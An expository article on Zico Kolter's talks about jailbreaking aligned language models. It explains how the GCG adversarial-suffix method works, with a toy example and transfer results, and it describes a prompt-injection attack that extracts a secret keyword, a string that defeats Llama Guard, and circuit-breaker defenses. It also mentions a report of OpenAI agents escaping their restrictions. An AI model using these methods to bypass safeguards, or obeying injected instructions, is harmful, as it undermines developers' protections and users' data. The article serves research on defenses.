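# Zico Kolter's lectures on adversarial attacks and the robustness of aligned language models

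## The lectures and the problem they address

Zico Kolter is a computer scientist who heads the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 2023 he has given a series of academic talks on whether a language model trained to refuse harmful requests will still refuse when someone tries hard to make it comply. His answer has changed over those years, but the standard he applies has stayed about the same. In *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems*, the abstract of a conference keynote, Kolter (2025) wrote that developers need to be able to "strictly enforce desired policies", which is much more demanding than requiring a model to behave well with ordinary users.

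### How a model learns to refuse

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It writes by making this prediction repeatedly. In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a talk to AI alignment researchers, Kolter (2023) described the two stages in which developers build such a model.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model on a large amount of raw text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the model that determine its output) until it predicts the next token well. Kolter put the amount at about ten trillion tokens but said this was a guess, since he does not work at the companies concerned. Text on that scale includes a lot of material that no company wants its product to repeat.

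Developers therefore fine-tune the model in a second stage, on a smaller and more specialized set of examples. Some examples show the model how to follow instructions, and others reflect which answers people prefer. Others are refusals, such as a request for bomb-making instructions followed by an apology and a "no". Training on these is called refusal training. The developer cannot list every harmful request, but the model generalizes from the examples and declines requests that were not among them. Researchers in this field call the result an aligned language model, using "aligned" more narrowly than people do in debates about whether AI systems share human values. Kolter granted that the method works very well in normal use but had doubts about abnormal use.

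A jailbreak is an input that gets an aligned model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. Researchers compare methods by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behavior. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters, which some developers publish, and can calculate how each change to the input would change the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, like someone using a commercial chatbot. An attack built against one model sometimes works on another, which researchers call transfer. White-box access to one model can therefore help an attacker break a model they can only query. Kolter and his co-authors used transfer in greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the automatic method they published in July 2023.

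### Ten years of fooled image classifiers

Kolter worked on an older version of the problem before he turned to chatbots. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, and the classic cases are photographs. Madry, an MIT computer scientist who worked on the same problem, used a slide in which a classifier is 91 percent confident that a picture shows an airplane. After a faint layer of noise is added, scaled down to 0.005, the same classifier is 99 percent confident that the picture shows a radiator. The noise looks like static, but the attacker has computed it to cause the error.

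Ordinary training picks parameters θ that make the average loss L(θ; x, y) small, where x is a picture, y is its correct label, and the loss measures how wrong the classifier is. The attacker keeps θ fixed and looks for a change δ that makes L(θ; x + δ, y) as large as possible, while keeping the size of δ below some limit ε so that a person wouldn't notice the change. The most direct defense, adversarial training, finds the worst δ for each picture during training and adjusts θ so that the classifier gets the altered picture right as well.

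Researchers proposed many other defenses, and attackers kept breaking them. *Report Security for AI*, a survey of the field, notes that carefully crafted attacks defeated defenses published in elite venues. In a set of slides, Nicholas Carlini (2021), a security researcher who broke a number of these defenses, contrasted the loss surfaces of an ordinary classifier, an "obfuscated" one and an adversarially trained one. An obfuscated defense can make the surface so jagged that following its slope no longer leads an attacker to the adversarial examples, even though they still exist. The defense then passes its authors' tests but fails against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense. Carlini listed adversarial training and certified defenses under the heading that not everything is broken.

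### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defense comes with a proof that no change below a given size can alter the classifier's answer. The proof covers even attacks nobody has invented yet, which testing cannot do. Kolter's group produced two of the best-known methods. SCAI's *Zico KOLTER* (2025), a biography by the organizers of a Singapore AI conference, credits him with the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness.

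Eric Wong and Kolter's 2018 method uses a convex relaxation. Many networks consist largely of units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. The bend at zero makes it very hard to work out everything the network might do when the input can vary, so Wong and Kolter replaced it with a looser, simpler shape that contains it. For example, if the number entering a unit can range from −1 to 3 over all permitted changes to a picture, then when a 0 enters, the real unit outputs 0, while the relaxed one may output anything from 0 to 0.75. With every unit relaxed, the possible outputs form a region with flat sides, and standard optimization can bound the worst case inside it. If the correct label still scores highest in that worst case, it also does so in the real network, because the region contains all the real outputs. A picture can fail this test just because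 the relaxation is too loose, even if no permitted change would make the real network mislabel it.

Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, does not look inside the network at all. Make many copies of a picture, add fresh random noise to each, classify them all and take the majority vote. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and that "pig" gets 90 percent of the votes. Now an attacker alters the original picture. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the new cloud overlaps most of the old one, so the vote can only shift so far. If the alteration has length d (the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes), the share for "pig" is at least

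Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − d/0.5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.3 this comes to about 75 percent. It reaches one half only at d = 0.64, so below that length no alteration of any kind can overturn the majority. (In practice the 90 percent is an estimate from a finite number of copies, and the guarantee holds with very high probability instead of certainty.)

A radius of 0.64 is small for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains about 150,000 numbers. An attacker who spreads a change of that length evenly over them moves each by 0.0017, less than half of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Adding more noise would increase the radius, but the classifier would then have to recognize pigs in pictures that are mostly noise, and it would get more of them wrong.

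Kolter later judged this work harshly. At ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in April 2025, he reviewed ten years of his group's research and asked why it had not had more impact. According to one attendee's notes, he said that the certified systems handled only a tiny amount of noise and that the classifiers became much worse at their ordinary job. He also thought that researchers had fitted their threat model, the statement of what an attacker is able to do, to the methods they already had. In the attendee's paraphrase, this was a toy problem and the field had not solved even that. The notes are a summary and can't be relied on for his exact words, but he expressed much the same judgment in his December 2023 talk, which has a transcript. He said there that a decade of work on images had brought little or no progress, and that the available defenses reduced performance so much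 that "no one makes that trade-off".

The complaint about threat models has support outside his group. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) cites work from 2018 on attackers who do not respect the limit ε. That limit loses most of its meaning with language models, because someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can add a paragraph of nonsense to the request, and the result does not need to look like the original. A proof about small changes would be of little use against such an attack, so the certificates did not apply directly to language models.

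### Whether worst cases matter, and "Safe Mode"

Kolter addressed whether robustness is the right goal, given how much it demands, in February 2023, in the opening talk at SaTML, a new conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *Reflections on SaTML 2023* (2023), a blog post by attendees from the AI company Arthur, reports that he described a proposal he had heard many times, which was to define robustness by what practitioners care about, such as coping with data that differ from the training data, rather than by the worst case. He responded with a picture of a pig that a classifier had labeled an airplane. He argued that recognizing an object is a very basic task, and that if the technology fails at it, even only under attack, researchers should try to make sure that it can succeed.

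Arthur's blogger was not persuaded, and asked why machines should match people in everything when they could serve specific and useful purposes. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* instead suggests changing the larger system around the model, or having managers decide whether the risk is acceptable. Both replies are somewhat convincing for the pig example, because few people stand to gain from disguising a pig. They are less convincing for a chatbot that holds dangerous information, because the attacker has an obvious motive.

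Later that month, Kolter also looked beyond the model itself in a lightning talk at a San Francisco workshop that drew 80 machine learning researchers. *Alignment Workshop talks* (Ngo, 2023) lists the talk as "'Safe Mode': the case for (manually) verifying the output of LLMs". Manual checking does not require a robust model, but someone must have the time and knowledge to do it, so it suits a draft contract much better than a chatbot with millions of users. It also does not stop users who want harmful answers, since they are the ones reading the output.

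In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini used the same history to warn alignment researchers that their field might be in a similar position in ten years.

### The record of the talks

Kolter almost certainly gave his University of Notre Dame lecture on 12 April 2024, the date in one of the university's listings. Another listing, *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024), scheduled him for 19 January as the first of eight lectures. However, the student newspaper report *Wisconsin professor cautions against adversarial machine learning, generative AI* (The Observer, 2024) shows that Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin gave the first lecture. Kolter's talk is available as a podcast episode, ThinkND's *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*.

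The Simons Institute, a center for theoretical computer science at Berkeley, held a workshop on language models in August 2023 at which Carlini spoke on attacks. Kolter spoke at the institute on 16 April 2025, at an event co-organized by IVADO, a Canadian research consortium. The schedule in IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* (2025) lists him without a talk title. IVADO's recap, *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025), points readers to online recordings of the sessions.

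The SaTML retrospective is available as an hour-long video, Kolter (2023), in *Robustness in machine learning*. There is a conference page for July 2023, ICML's *Zico Kolter*, and only a listing for spring 2024, Kolter, in *AI Robustness and Security in the Age of LLMs*. The talk at INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, has an abstract, Kolter (2024), in *AI Safety and Robustness*, and a video that Class Central's *AI Safety and Robustness* lists at 44 minutes. SoLaR's *List of accepted papers*, a workshop program, lists a talk at the NeurIPS conference that winter, and Kolter also spoke at the AI Security Forum in Paris in February 2025. The abstract for his Caltech talk, Kolter (2025), in *Recent Advances in AI Safety and Robustness*, closely follows the one for ICLR.

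| Date | Venue | Title | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | SaTML | Robustness in machine learning: a five-year retrospective | Video |
| February 2023 | Alignment Workshop, San Francisco | "Safe Mode": the case for (manually) verifying the output of LLMs | Recording |
| July 2023 | ICML workshop on adversarial machine learning | Adversarial attacks on aligned models (subject) | Abstract |
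| December 2023 | Alignment Workshop | Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models | Transcript |
| 12 April 2024 | University of Notre Dame | Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models | Audio |
| 15 May 2024 | MLSys | AI Robustness and Security in the Age of LLMs | Listing without abstract |
| 11 October 2024 | INSAIT, Sofia | AI Safety and Robustness: Recent Advances and Future Directions | Abstract and video |
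| December 2024 | SoLaR workshop, NeurIPS | LLM Robustness: Recent progress and the challenges ahead | Program entry |
| 16 April 2025 | Simons Institute, Berkeley | None on the schedule | Workshop recordings |
| April 2025 | ICLR | Building Safe and Robust AI Systems | Abstract and video |
| 12 May 2025 | Caltech | Recent Advances in AI Safety and Robustness | Abstract |

### Kolter's roles and interests

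Kolter now works in industry as well as academia. *Zico Kolter*, a biography published by the funder Schmidt Sciences, lists him as a director of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and chair of the board's safety and security committee. It also lists him as co-founder and chief technical advisor of Gray Swan AI, which sells security testing and defenses for AI systems.

Kolter still held his OpenAI post in September 2026. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, writes that Kolter heads the committee and that it has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. The report adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on a recent series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee that month, as he announced in *Personal statement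 on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' site, Kolter and Christiano are the only members of the OpenAI nonprofit's 11-person board who do not also sit on the board of its for-profit company. Kolter is therefore more distant from the investors than most of his colleagues, though he still shares responsibility for the releases.

As a security company, Gray Swan benefits both when customers believe that attacks are serious and when they believe that its defenses work. On its website, the company presents the July 2023 attack paper by Zou, Wang and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, as its own research.

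Kolter gave his pessimistic talks in 2023, before he took on commitments to OpenAI and Gray Swan that might bias him, and his hopeful ones afterward. His biographies for ICML in July 2023 and the University of Notre Dame in April 2024 mention Carnegie Mellon and the engineering company Bosch, but neither OpenAI nor Gray Swan. *Prof. Zico Kolter from Carnegie Mellon University gave an invited lecture*, INSAIT's announcement of the October 2024 lecture it hosted, mentions both OpenAI and Gray Swan. In the abstract for that lecture, Kolter reported that attackers had failed for a month to break a model "we have deployed". This doesn't make the hopeful view wrong, but results from people with no stake in either company should count for more.

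## The 2023 position: refusal training can be bypassed and no fix is known

By the end of 2023, Kolter held that anyone with an open model could find text that defeats refusal training, that the same text often worked on other companies' chatbots, and that nobody knew how to stop it. His July abstract for an ICML workshop, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, covers the method, its surprising success against ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and, in half a sentence, what this might mean for robustness. In his December talk, he spent much more time on whether the attacks mattered. He argued that the main danger was in systems that use a language model to process other people's text, which the abstract doesn't mention.

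### What refusal training leaves in place

Kolter's first claim was that fine-tuning does not remove harmful knowledge. He said developers have "just kind of plastered over it" with an intention not to reveal it, and that an attacker can get around that intention in the right situation.

Later experiments support him. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared pretrained models with their aligned versions and found that the two differed mostly in how they predicted the first few tokens of a reply. They then took a version of Meta's open model Llama 2 that had no refusal training and started its replies with the opening words of a refusal. The share of harmful requests it answered fell from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the wording. A model can therefore look safe just because its replies begin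 like refusals.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the aligned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples. After six training steps, its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. The model could hardly have learned the content of those answers from so little training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which even harmless training data, grade-school math problems, weakened a Llama 2 model's refusals.

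Developers can extend the effect of refusal training further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that, averaged over three models, suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training. This addresses the shallowness that Qi and colleagues found but not Kolter's more basic complaint, because the knowledge is still in the model.

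### How GCG finds a suffix

GCG leaves the harmful request as it is, adds a string of tokens (a suffix) to the end, and keeps changing the suffix until the model is likely to agree. The attacker doesn't have to know the harmful answer, only how a cooperative reply would begin, for example "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. If x is the request, s the suffix and y₁ to yₕ the tokens of that opening, the attacker looks for the s that maximizes

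log p(y₁ | x, s) + log p(y₂ | x, s, y₁) + … + log p(yₕ | x, s, y₁, …, yₕ₋₁)

Each term is the log probability of one token, given that the model has already written the earlier ones, so the attacker can compute the score without generating any replies. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, explain that the opening restates the request because a suffix could otherwise make "Sure" a likely reply by changing the subject and asking for a joke.

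Kolter called it amazing that the rest of the answer then follows, although the attacker has optimized only the opening. Qi and colleagues' explanation is that training examples almost never start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through, so refusal training has little effect on what comes after an agreeing start. When they placed the first tokens of harmful answers in the replies of aligned models, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50 percent as they supplied more tokens. Kolter had said that GCG works much better than pasting in a fake agreeing reply, because the model has not produced the fake one itself. The experiment suggests that the model need not produce the agreeing words, as long as they begin its own reply.

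The search for a suffix is hard because tokens are discrete. Someone attacking an image classifier can adjust pixels slightly by following the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, but there are no intermediate steps between one token and another. According to the account Kolter and his co-authors published through Gray Swan, models like Llama have about 32,000 tokens. A two-token suffix can therefore take about a billion forms, and each further token multiplies that number by 32,000.

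Smoothly adjusting the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model would almost never produce a real token, and a public chatbot accepts only text. GCG instead uses the gradient to estimate how mixing in a little of each possible token at each position would change the score. These estimates are often wrong for a complete swap, so GCG uses them only to make a shortlist. It then runs the model on each shortlisted swap, keeps the best one and repeats the process from there.

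Here is a toy example with invented numbers. Suppose that a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about teapots, and that an attacker starts with the suffix "apple apple". The model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01, and "here" after "Sure" a probability of 0.5, so the score is log 0.01 + log 0.5 = −5.3. The gradient produces a shortlist of four changes:

| Change | Gain predicted by the gradient | Actual score |
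|---|---|---|
| First token to "brick" | +2.0 | −5.6 |
| First token to "cloud" | +1.6 | −4.1 |
| Second token to "drum" | +1.8 | −4.7 |
| Second token to "river" | +0.4 | −5.2 |

"Brick" has the best predicted score but makes the actual score worse. The attacker keeps "cloud apple", which raises the probability of the agreeing start from 0.5 percent to about 1.7 percent, and computes new gradients from there.

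To find a suffix that works widely, the attacker adds up the scores for many requests and several models, then searches for one suffix that does well on the total. Kolter described GCG as about the simplest method that uses gradients. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, differs mainly in that it considers one position at a time.

### What the attack achieved in 2023

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, AdvBench, to measure the attack's success. It has 500 harmful strings, which the attacker must get the model to reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviors, written as instructions. For a behavior, the attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply, even if its answer wouldn't work. Kolter demonstrated the attack live on GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT, by getting it to explain how to hot-wire a car, and admitted he had no idea whether the explanation was right.

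Zou and colleagues obtained their results in 2023, on models that developers have since replaced. With white-box access, GCG got Vicuna-7B, an open model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, to reproduce 88 percent of the test strings. AutoPrompt got it to reproduce 25 percent. With GCG, Llama 2 reproduced 57 percent. The researchers also optimized one suffix per model on 25 behaviors and tried it on 100 new ones. The suffix for Vicuna worked on 98 percent of the new behaviors, and the one for Llama 2 worked on 84 percent.

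To test transfer, Kolter and his coauthors built suffixes against two similar open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then added them to 388 harmful requests and sent these to commercial models.

| Model | Request alone | Best single short suffix | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

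People usually cite the last column, which counts a request as answered if any of three short suffixes, or a longer one made by joining them, succeeded. This fairly measures what a patient attacker can do, but it overstates how reliably any one suffix transfers. The researchers also counted leniently for Google's PaLM-2, sampling eight replies to each request and recording a success if any complied.

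Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found much less transfer. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* tested GCG suffixes on 13 open models, using a stricter test of whether a reply was harmful. It reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little to GPT-4. Suffixes built with the original method had no effect on average on three of the open models, including Llama 2 7B, and suffixes built for one size of Llama 2 failed on the other.

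The resistant models had all been trained with preference optimization, which uses judgments about which of two answers is better. Attacks succeeded easily on models that developers had only fine-tuned on example answers. Even direct attacks on the larger Llama 2 raised the rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average, though Meade and colleagues stopped each search after at most a day. Kolter's statement in December that the attack "just works" on open models was therefore too broad.

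### Why a suffix transfers

Kolter said nobody knew why an attack trained on Llama would work on ChatGPT, and he could offer only hypotheses. One was that the models have similar architectures, which he did not believe "for a second". Another was distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which could explain the attack's high success rate against GPT-3.5 but not its success against unrelated models.

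He thought the most likely cause was shared pretraining data, and drew on an idea from image research. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), from Madry's group, traced adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that help a classifier predict the right label but are brittle and make no sense to people. Two classifiers trained on similar images may learn the same patterns, so the same noise can fool both. Kolter suggested that odd sequences of tokens might likewise mean something to a language model, such as "do what I tell you", and that reading them this way might help it predict internet text.

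The GCG paper proposed testing the distillation hypothesis by making distilled copies of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether attacks on the copies transferred better. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran a similar test on open models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts only. The two models then represented prompts more similarly, and jailbreaks built on the imitator worked better on the original. Since this training changed neither the architecture nor the pretraining data, distillation can increase transfer by itself. Angell and colleagues also compared 20 models in pairs and found no pair with very similar representations but weak transfer. Pretraining on the same text could be one source of that similarity.

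*One Leak Away* (2025) gives some support to Kolter's emphasis on pretraining. It used a pretrained model's internal representations to predict, with about 75 percent accuracy, which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned version not used to train the predictor. But those versions were all fine-tuned from the same model, whereas Kolter was trying to explain transfer between models from different companies.

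The idea that suffixes carry meaning has also held up fairly well. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, optimized a suffix to make models answer harmless questions point by point. When added to harmful requests, the same suffix got Llama 2 to comply 67.8 percent of the time. A suffix for answers in verse never worked on Llama 2, so only some features have this effect. People also understand a point-by-point format, unlike the non-robust features of images. Kolter mentioned a similar case, in which GCG's search had found a phrase that people already used in handwritten jailbreaks. He took this as a hopeful sign that there might be fewer effective suffixes than the number of possible ones suggests.

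Kolter returned to the question in Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. The team generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models and measured how far each suffix moved the model's internal state along its "refusal direction", the difference between its average internal state on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. The further a suffix pushed the state away from refusal, the more likely it was to work on prompts it had not been built for. An increase of one standard deviation in this push multiplied the odds of success by 3.6 to 35, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the original prompt and the new one had little influence.

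*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) traces the suffix's effect to the last few tokens before the reply. At those tokens, the model draws unusually heavily on the suffix and less on the request, and this pattern is strongest for suffixes that work on many requests.

These results explain fairly well what a successful suffix does inside a model, but they explain less about why models from different companies share the weakness. Finding out would require training otherwise identical models on different pretraining data. None of these studies did that, so Kolter's favored explanation is still plausible but untested.

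### From chatbots to untrusted data

Kolter asked whether anyone should care. He conceded that the chatbots of 2023 mostly repeated or combined what was already on the internet, where people can find much worse than instructions for hot-wiring a car. More capable models might change that, but he wanted to show that there was already a problem.

His example was prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads for its user. Suppose a developer gives a model a secret keyword, tells it never to reveal the keyword, and marks off a block of data whose instructions it must ignore. The user asks for a summary of a web page, unaware that the page contains an instruction to ignore everything else and give the keyword. GPT-4 resisted this plain version. Kolter said an attacker could use automatic search to find text that makes the model act as if the data block had ended,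 after which it would follow the instruction.

*Not what you've signed up for* had already described such attacks in February 2023, including one that hid its first instruction in the middle of a Wikipedia article. Kolter's contribution was to connect them with automatic attacks and with the familiar security rule against running a stranger's program without safeguards. He called tokens a language model's "byte code", the low-level instructions that a machine carries out. A model that reads a stranger's text is therefore in effect running a stranger's program.

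The comparison is inexact because a computer carries out every valid instruction, while a model follows an injected one only some of the time, as GPT-4's refusal showed. But an attacker can try many times, and the model has no firm boundary between the developer's instructions and the data. The harm depends on what the system can do. A model that only writes summaries can mislead its reader, while one that can send email could pass on private documents.

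Kolter's other example was Llama Guard, a language model that labels conversations safe or unsafe. Meta had released it on the Thursday before his talk, and *Llama Guard* (2023) presents it as a safeguard for both what users write and what a model answers. Kolter's group ran GCG on it the same day and found a string that made it label a question about building a bomb as safe. He said the same string worked on anything else. He acknowledged that Meta had not designed the tool to resist such attacks, but thought it odd to rely on a moderator that anyone could disable by pasting in some text. This was an easy case because Meta had published the model's parameters. An attacker facing a moderator whose parameters were secret would have to rely on transfer or trial and error.

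### Why he doubted the defenses

Kolter again answered "we don't know" to the question of what could be done. He was pessimistic after ten years of work on images, where defenses had mostly failed, and he had a specific objection to each obvious remedy.

A filter that checks requests is also a model, so an attacker can search for text that fools both the filter and the chatbot. If the filter checks replies, the attacker can try to make the chatbot include text in its reply that fools the filter. Rewording each request before the chatbot sees it would break up an adversarial suffix, but an attacker can optimize against the rewording too. Kolter granted that these attacks are much harder in a black-box setting, where attackers can only query the model. Adversarial training fails in the white-box setting because the attacker finds another suffix. He thought it was still an open question whether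 it could protect a model in the black-box setting.

Early tests showed that simple defenses did better than Kolter's summary suggests. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that in late 2023 gradient-based attacks had trouble getting past two defenses: rewording the prompt, and perplexity filters, which block text to which a language model assigns very low probability. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), attackers who knew about the filter almost always got past one that scored the whole prompt, but only 20 percent of attacks got past one that scored it piece by piece.

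Filtering also blocked about one in ten ordinary prompts, and its protection doesn't extend to attacks in normal language. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter for Google's Gemini models caught gibberish very well but performed poorly against readable attacks.

A central part of Kolter's argument was that developers would not accept a defense that made their product worse. He said that about two months before the talk, his group's attacks had stopped working on ChatGPT, which would begin an answer and then withdraw it. This behavior later disappeared. He guessed that OpenAI had added a moderation model and then removed it because it disrupted normal use, but he could not confirm this. He thought such a defense was probably not worthwhile for chatbots.

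But Kolter's own account of Claude shows that a company had made attacks considerably more difficult and still had a usable product. Anthropic had evidently done something to make Claude 2 resistant and had extended it to Claude 1, and people were using both models. Kolter was unimpressed because his group could still break them with some manual work, and he reasoned that a good enough automatic search must be able to do whatever a person can. That is a sound reason to doubt that Claude was secure.

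Later work has weakened the claim that protecting a model must make it less useful. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) found that GCG suffixes shift a model's internal state toward concepts such as harmful content before it writes a word. Pushing the state back lowered the average harmfulness score of replies from Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, from 0.527 to 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1, without making the model refuse more harmless requests. On a Llama model, the score fell only from 0.340 to 0.201. Circuit breakers, the training method behind Kolter's more hopeful 2024 talks, also act on internal representations.

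### The decision to publish

Kolter and his co-authors released their code, their data and some working attacks. They acknowledged that this could help people obtain harmful content, but argued that the method was simple, that similar ones had already appeared, and that any determined team would have found it. They thought the additional harm would be small because handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely. But they expected the risk to grow as models began to act on their own, and wanted developers to know about the weakness before then. They also informed OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic in advance.

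The obvious objection to publishing the attack is that it helps attackers. Running someone else's code takes much less skill than finding a method, and the code remains available as models become more capable. In ordinary software security, researchers give a company time to repair a flaw before they announce it, but advance notice did little here because no fix was known. On the website for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the researchers wrote that it was unclear whether developers could ever fully patch the problem. As far as Kolter could tell, the companies had only blocked the exact string that appeared in a news article.

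The case for publishing the method was still stronger than the case against it in 2023, mainly because, as Kolter conceded, a jailbroken chatbot could do little harm at the time. The method also helped defenders. Meade and colleagues needed it to discover that preference optimization gives some protection, and Scherbakov and colleagues needed it to test their countermeasure. The case for publishing weakens as models improve, because a successful jailbreak can then do more damage.

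## The 2024 position: models can be made much harder to break

In December 2023, Kolter said of ten years' work on images that "we have not made progress or at least very much progress". In October 2024, he wrote in the abstract for his Sofia lecture that recent advances had "substantially improved the practical robustness of LLMs". In 2023 he still urged researchers to invest heavily in protecting systems that read untrusted text, but he had no defense to recommend. By June 2024 he had co-authored a paper that presented one. The listing for his MLSys keynote that May does not show whether he had already changed his mind.

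*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful output. Kolter contributed as an adviser to Gray Swan. On the company's website, Zou and colleagues present the method as a response to their own July 2023 attack.

### How circuit breakers work

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which later layers use to choose the next token. In Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. Mathematically, the list is an arrow pointing in some direction. Zou and colleagues train the model so that arrows that would normally lead to harmful text point in a useless direction instead. The model then tends to produce gibberish partway through a harmful answer.

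The training uses two sets of examples. For the harmful set, the researchers had an uncensored model write harmful requests and answers, then removed any that closely resembled their test questions. The ordinary set, called the retain set, contains everyday conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful. For Llama 3, they added examples of correct refusals. A model that already refuses well rarely produces a harmful answer, so they also deleted the requests from harmful examples and kept the answers. This teaches the model what to do once its refusal has failed.

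During training, the researchers run a frozen copy of the original model alongside the one they are changing. Let h be the frozen copy's representation of a harmful text and h′ the changing model's representation of the same text. Training reduces the loss

max(0, (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖))

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose that representations had only two numbers and that h = (3, 4):

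| h′ | Cosine similarity | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −5) | −0.8 | 0 |

The two models start out identical, so the loss starts at 1. It reaches zero at (4, −3), which has no component in the old direction. Turning further doesn't lower the loss, because negative values are replaced with zero (the "rectified" part). The researchers also tried pushing harmful representations toward a fixed random direction, but that training did not converge.

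For ordinary text, the loss is the distance between the two models' representations. If the frozen copy has (1, 2) and the model being trained has (1, 2.5), the loss is 0.5. Unlike cosine similarity, distance depends on a vector's length as well as its direction, so ordinary representations have to keep both.

At step t of T, the total loss is

α(1 − t/2T) × harmful loss + α(t/2T) × ordinary loss

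where α is a constant. For Llama 3 the researchers used 150 steps and set α to 10. The harmful and ordinary losses therefore have weights of 9.97 and 0.03 at the first step, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 each at the end. Training begins by disrupting the harmful representations and pays more and more attention to preserving the ordinary ones. It took 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

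### Aiming at the output

Kolter objected to adversarial training in 2023 because an attacker would just find another suffix. Circuit breakers avoid this problem if the representation behind a harmful answer does not depend on the attack that produced it, as Zou and colleagues argue. The developer then has to cover only the kinds of answer the model must never give. Because a model writes its answer one token at a time, the attacker also has to keep control throughout, and the defense can interrupt at any token. When the researchers started a reply with the opening words of harmful instructions, the defense had already redirected the representations before the model added a word.

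The developer still has to choose the harmful examples well. Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm and found that each was best protected against the category it was trained on. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, protected against the other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. The method also does not protect the classifiers Kolter had spent ten years on, because no label is harmful in itself. "Airplane" is only wrong when the picture shows something else, such as a pig.

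### What the paper found

Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers to two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They also built Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. They tested the models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, without any attack and with nine kinds of attack. The table shows attack success rates in percent. Its last row instead shows scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions.

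| | Mistral | Mistral, adversarial training | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3, circuit breakers | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| PAIR (a second language model writes the attacks) | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Input embedding (the attacker alters the numbers that represent the input) | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
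| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 |

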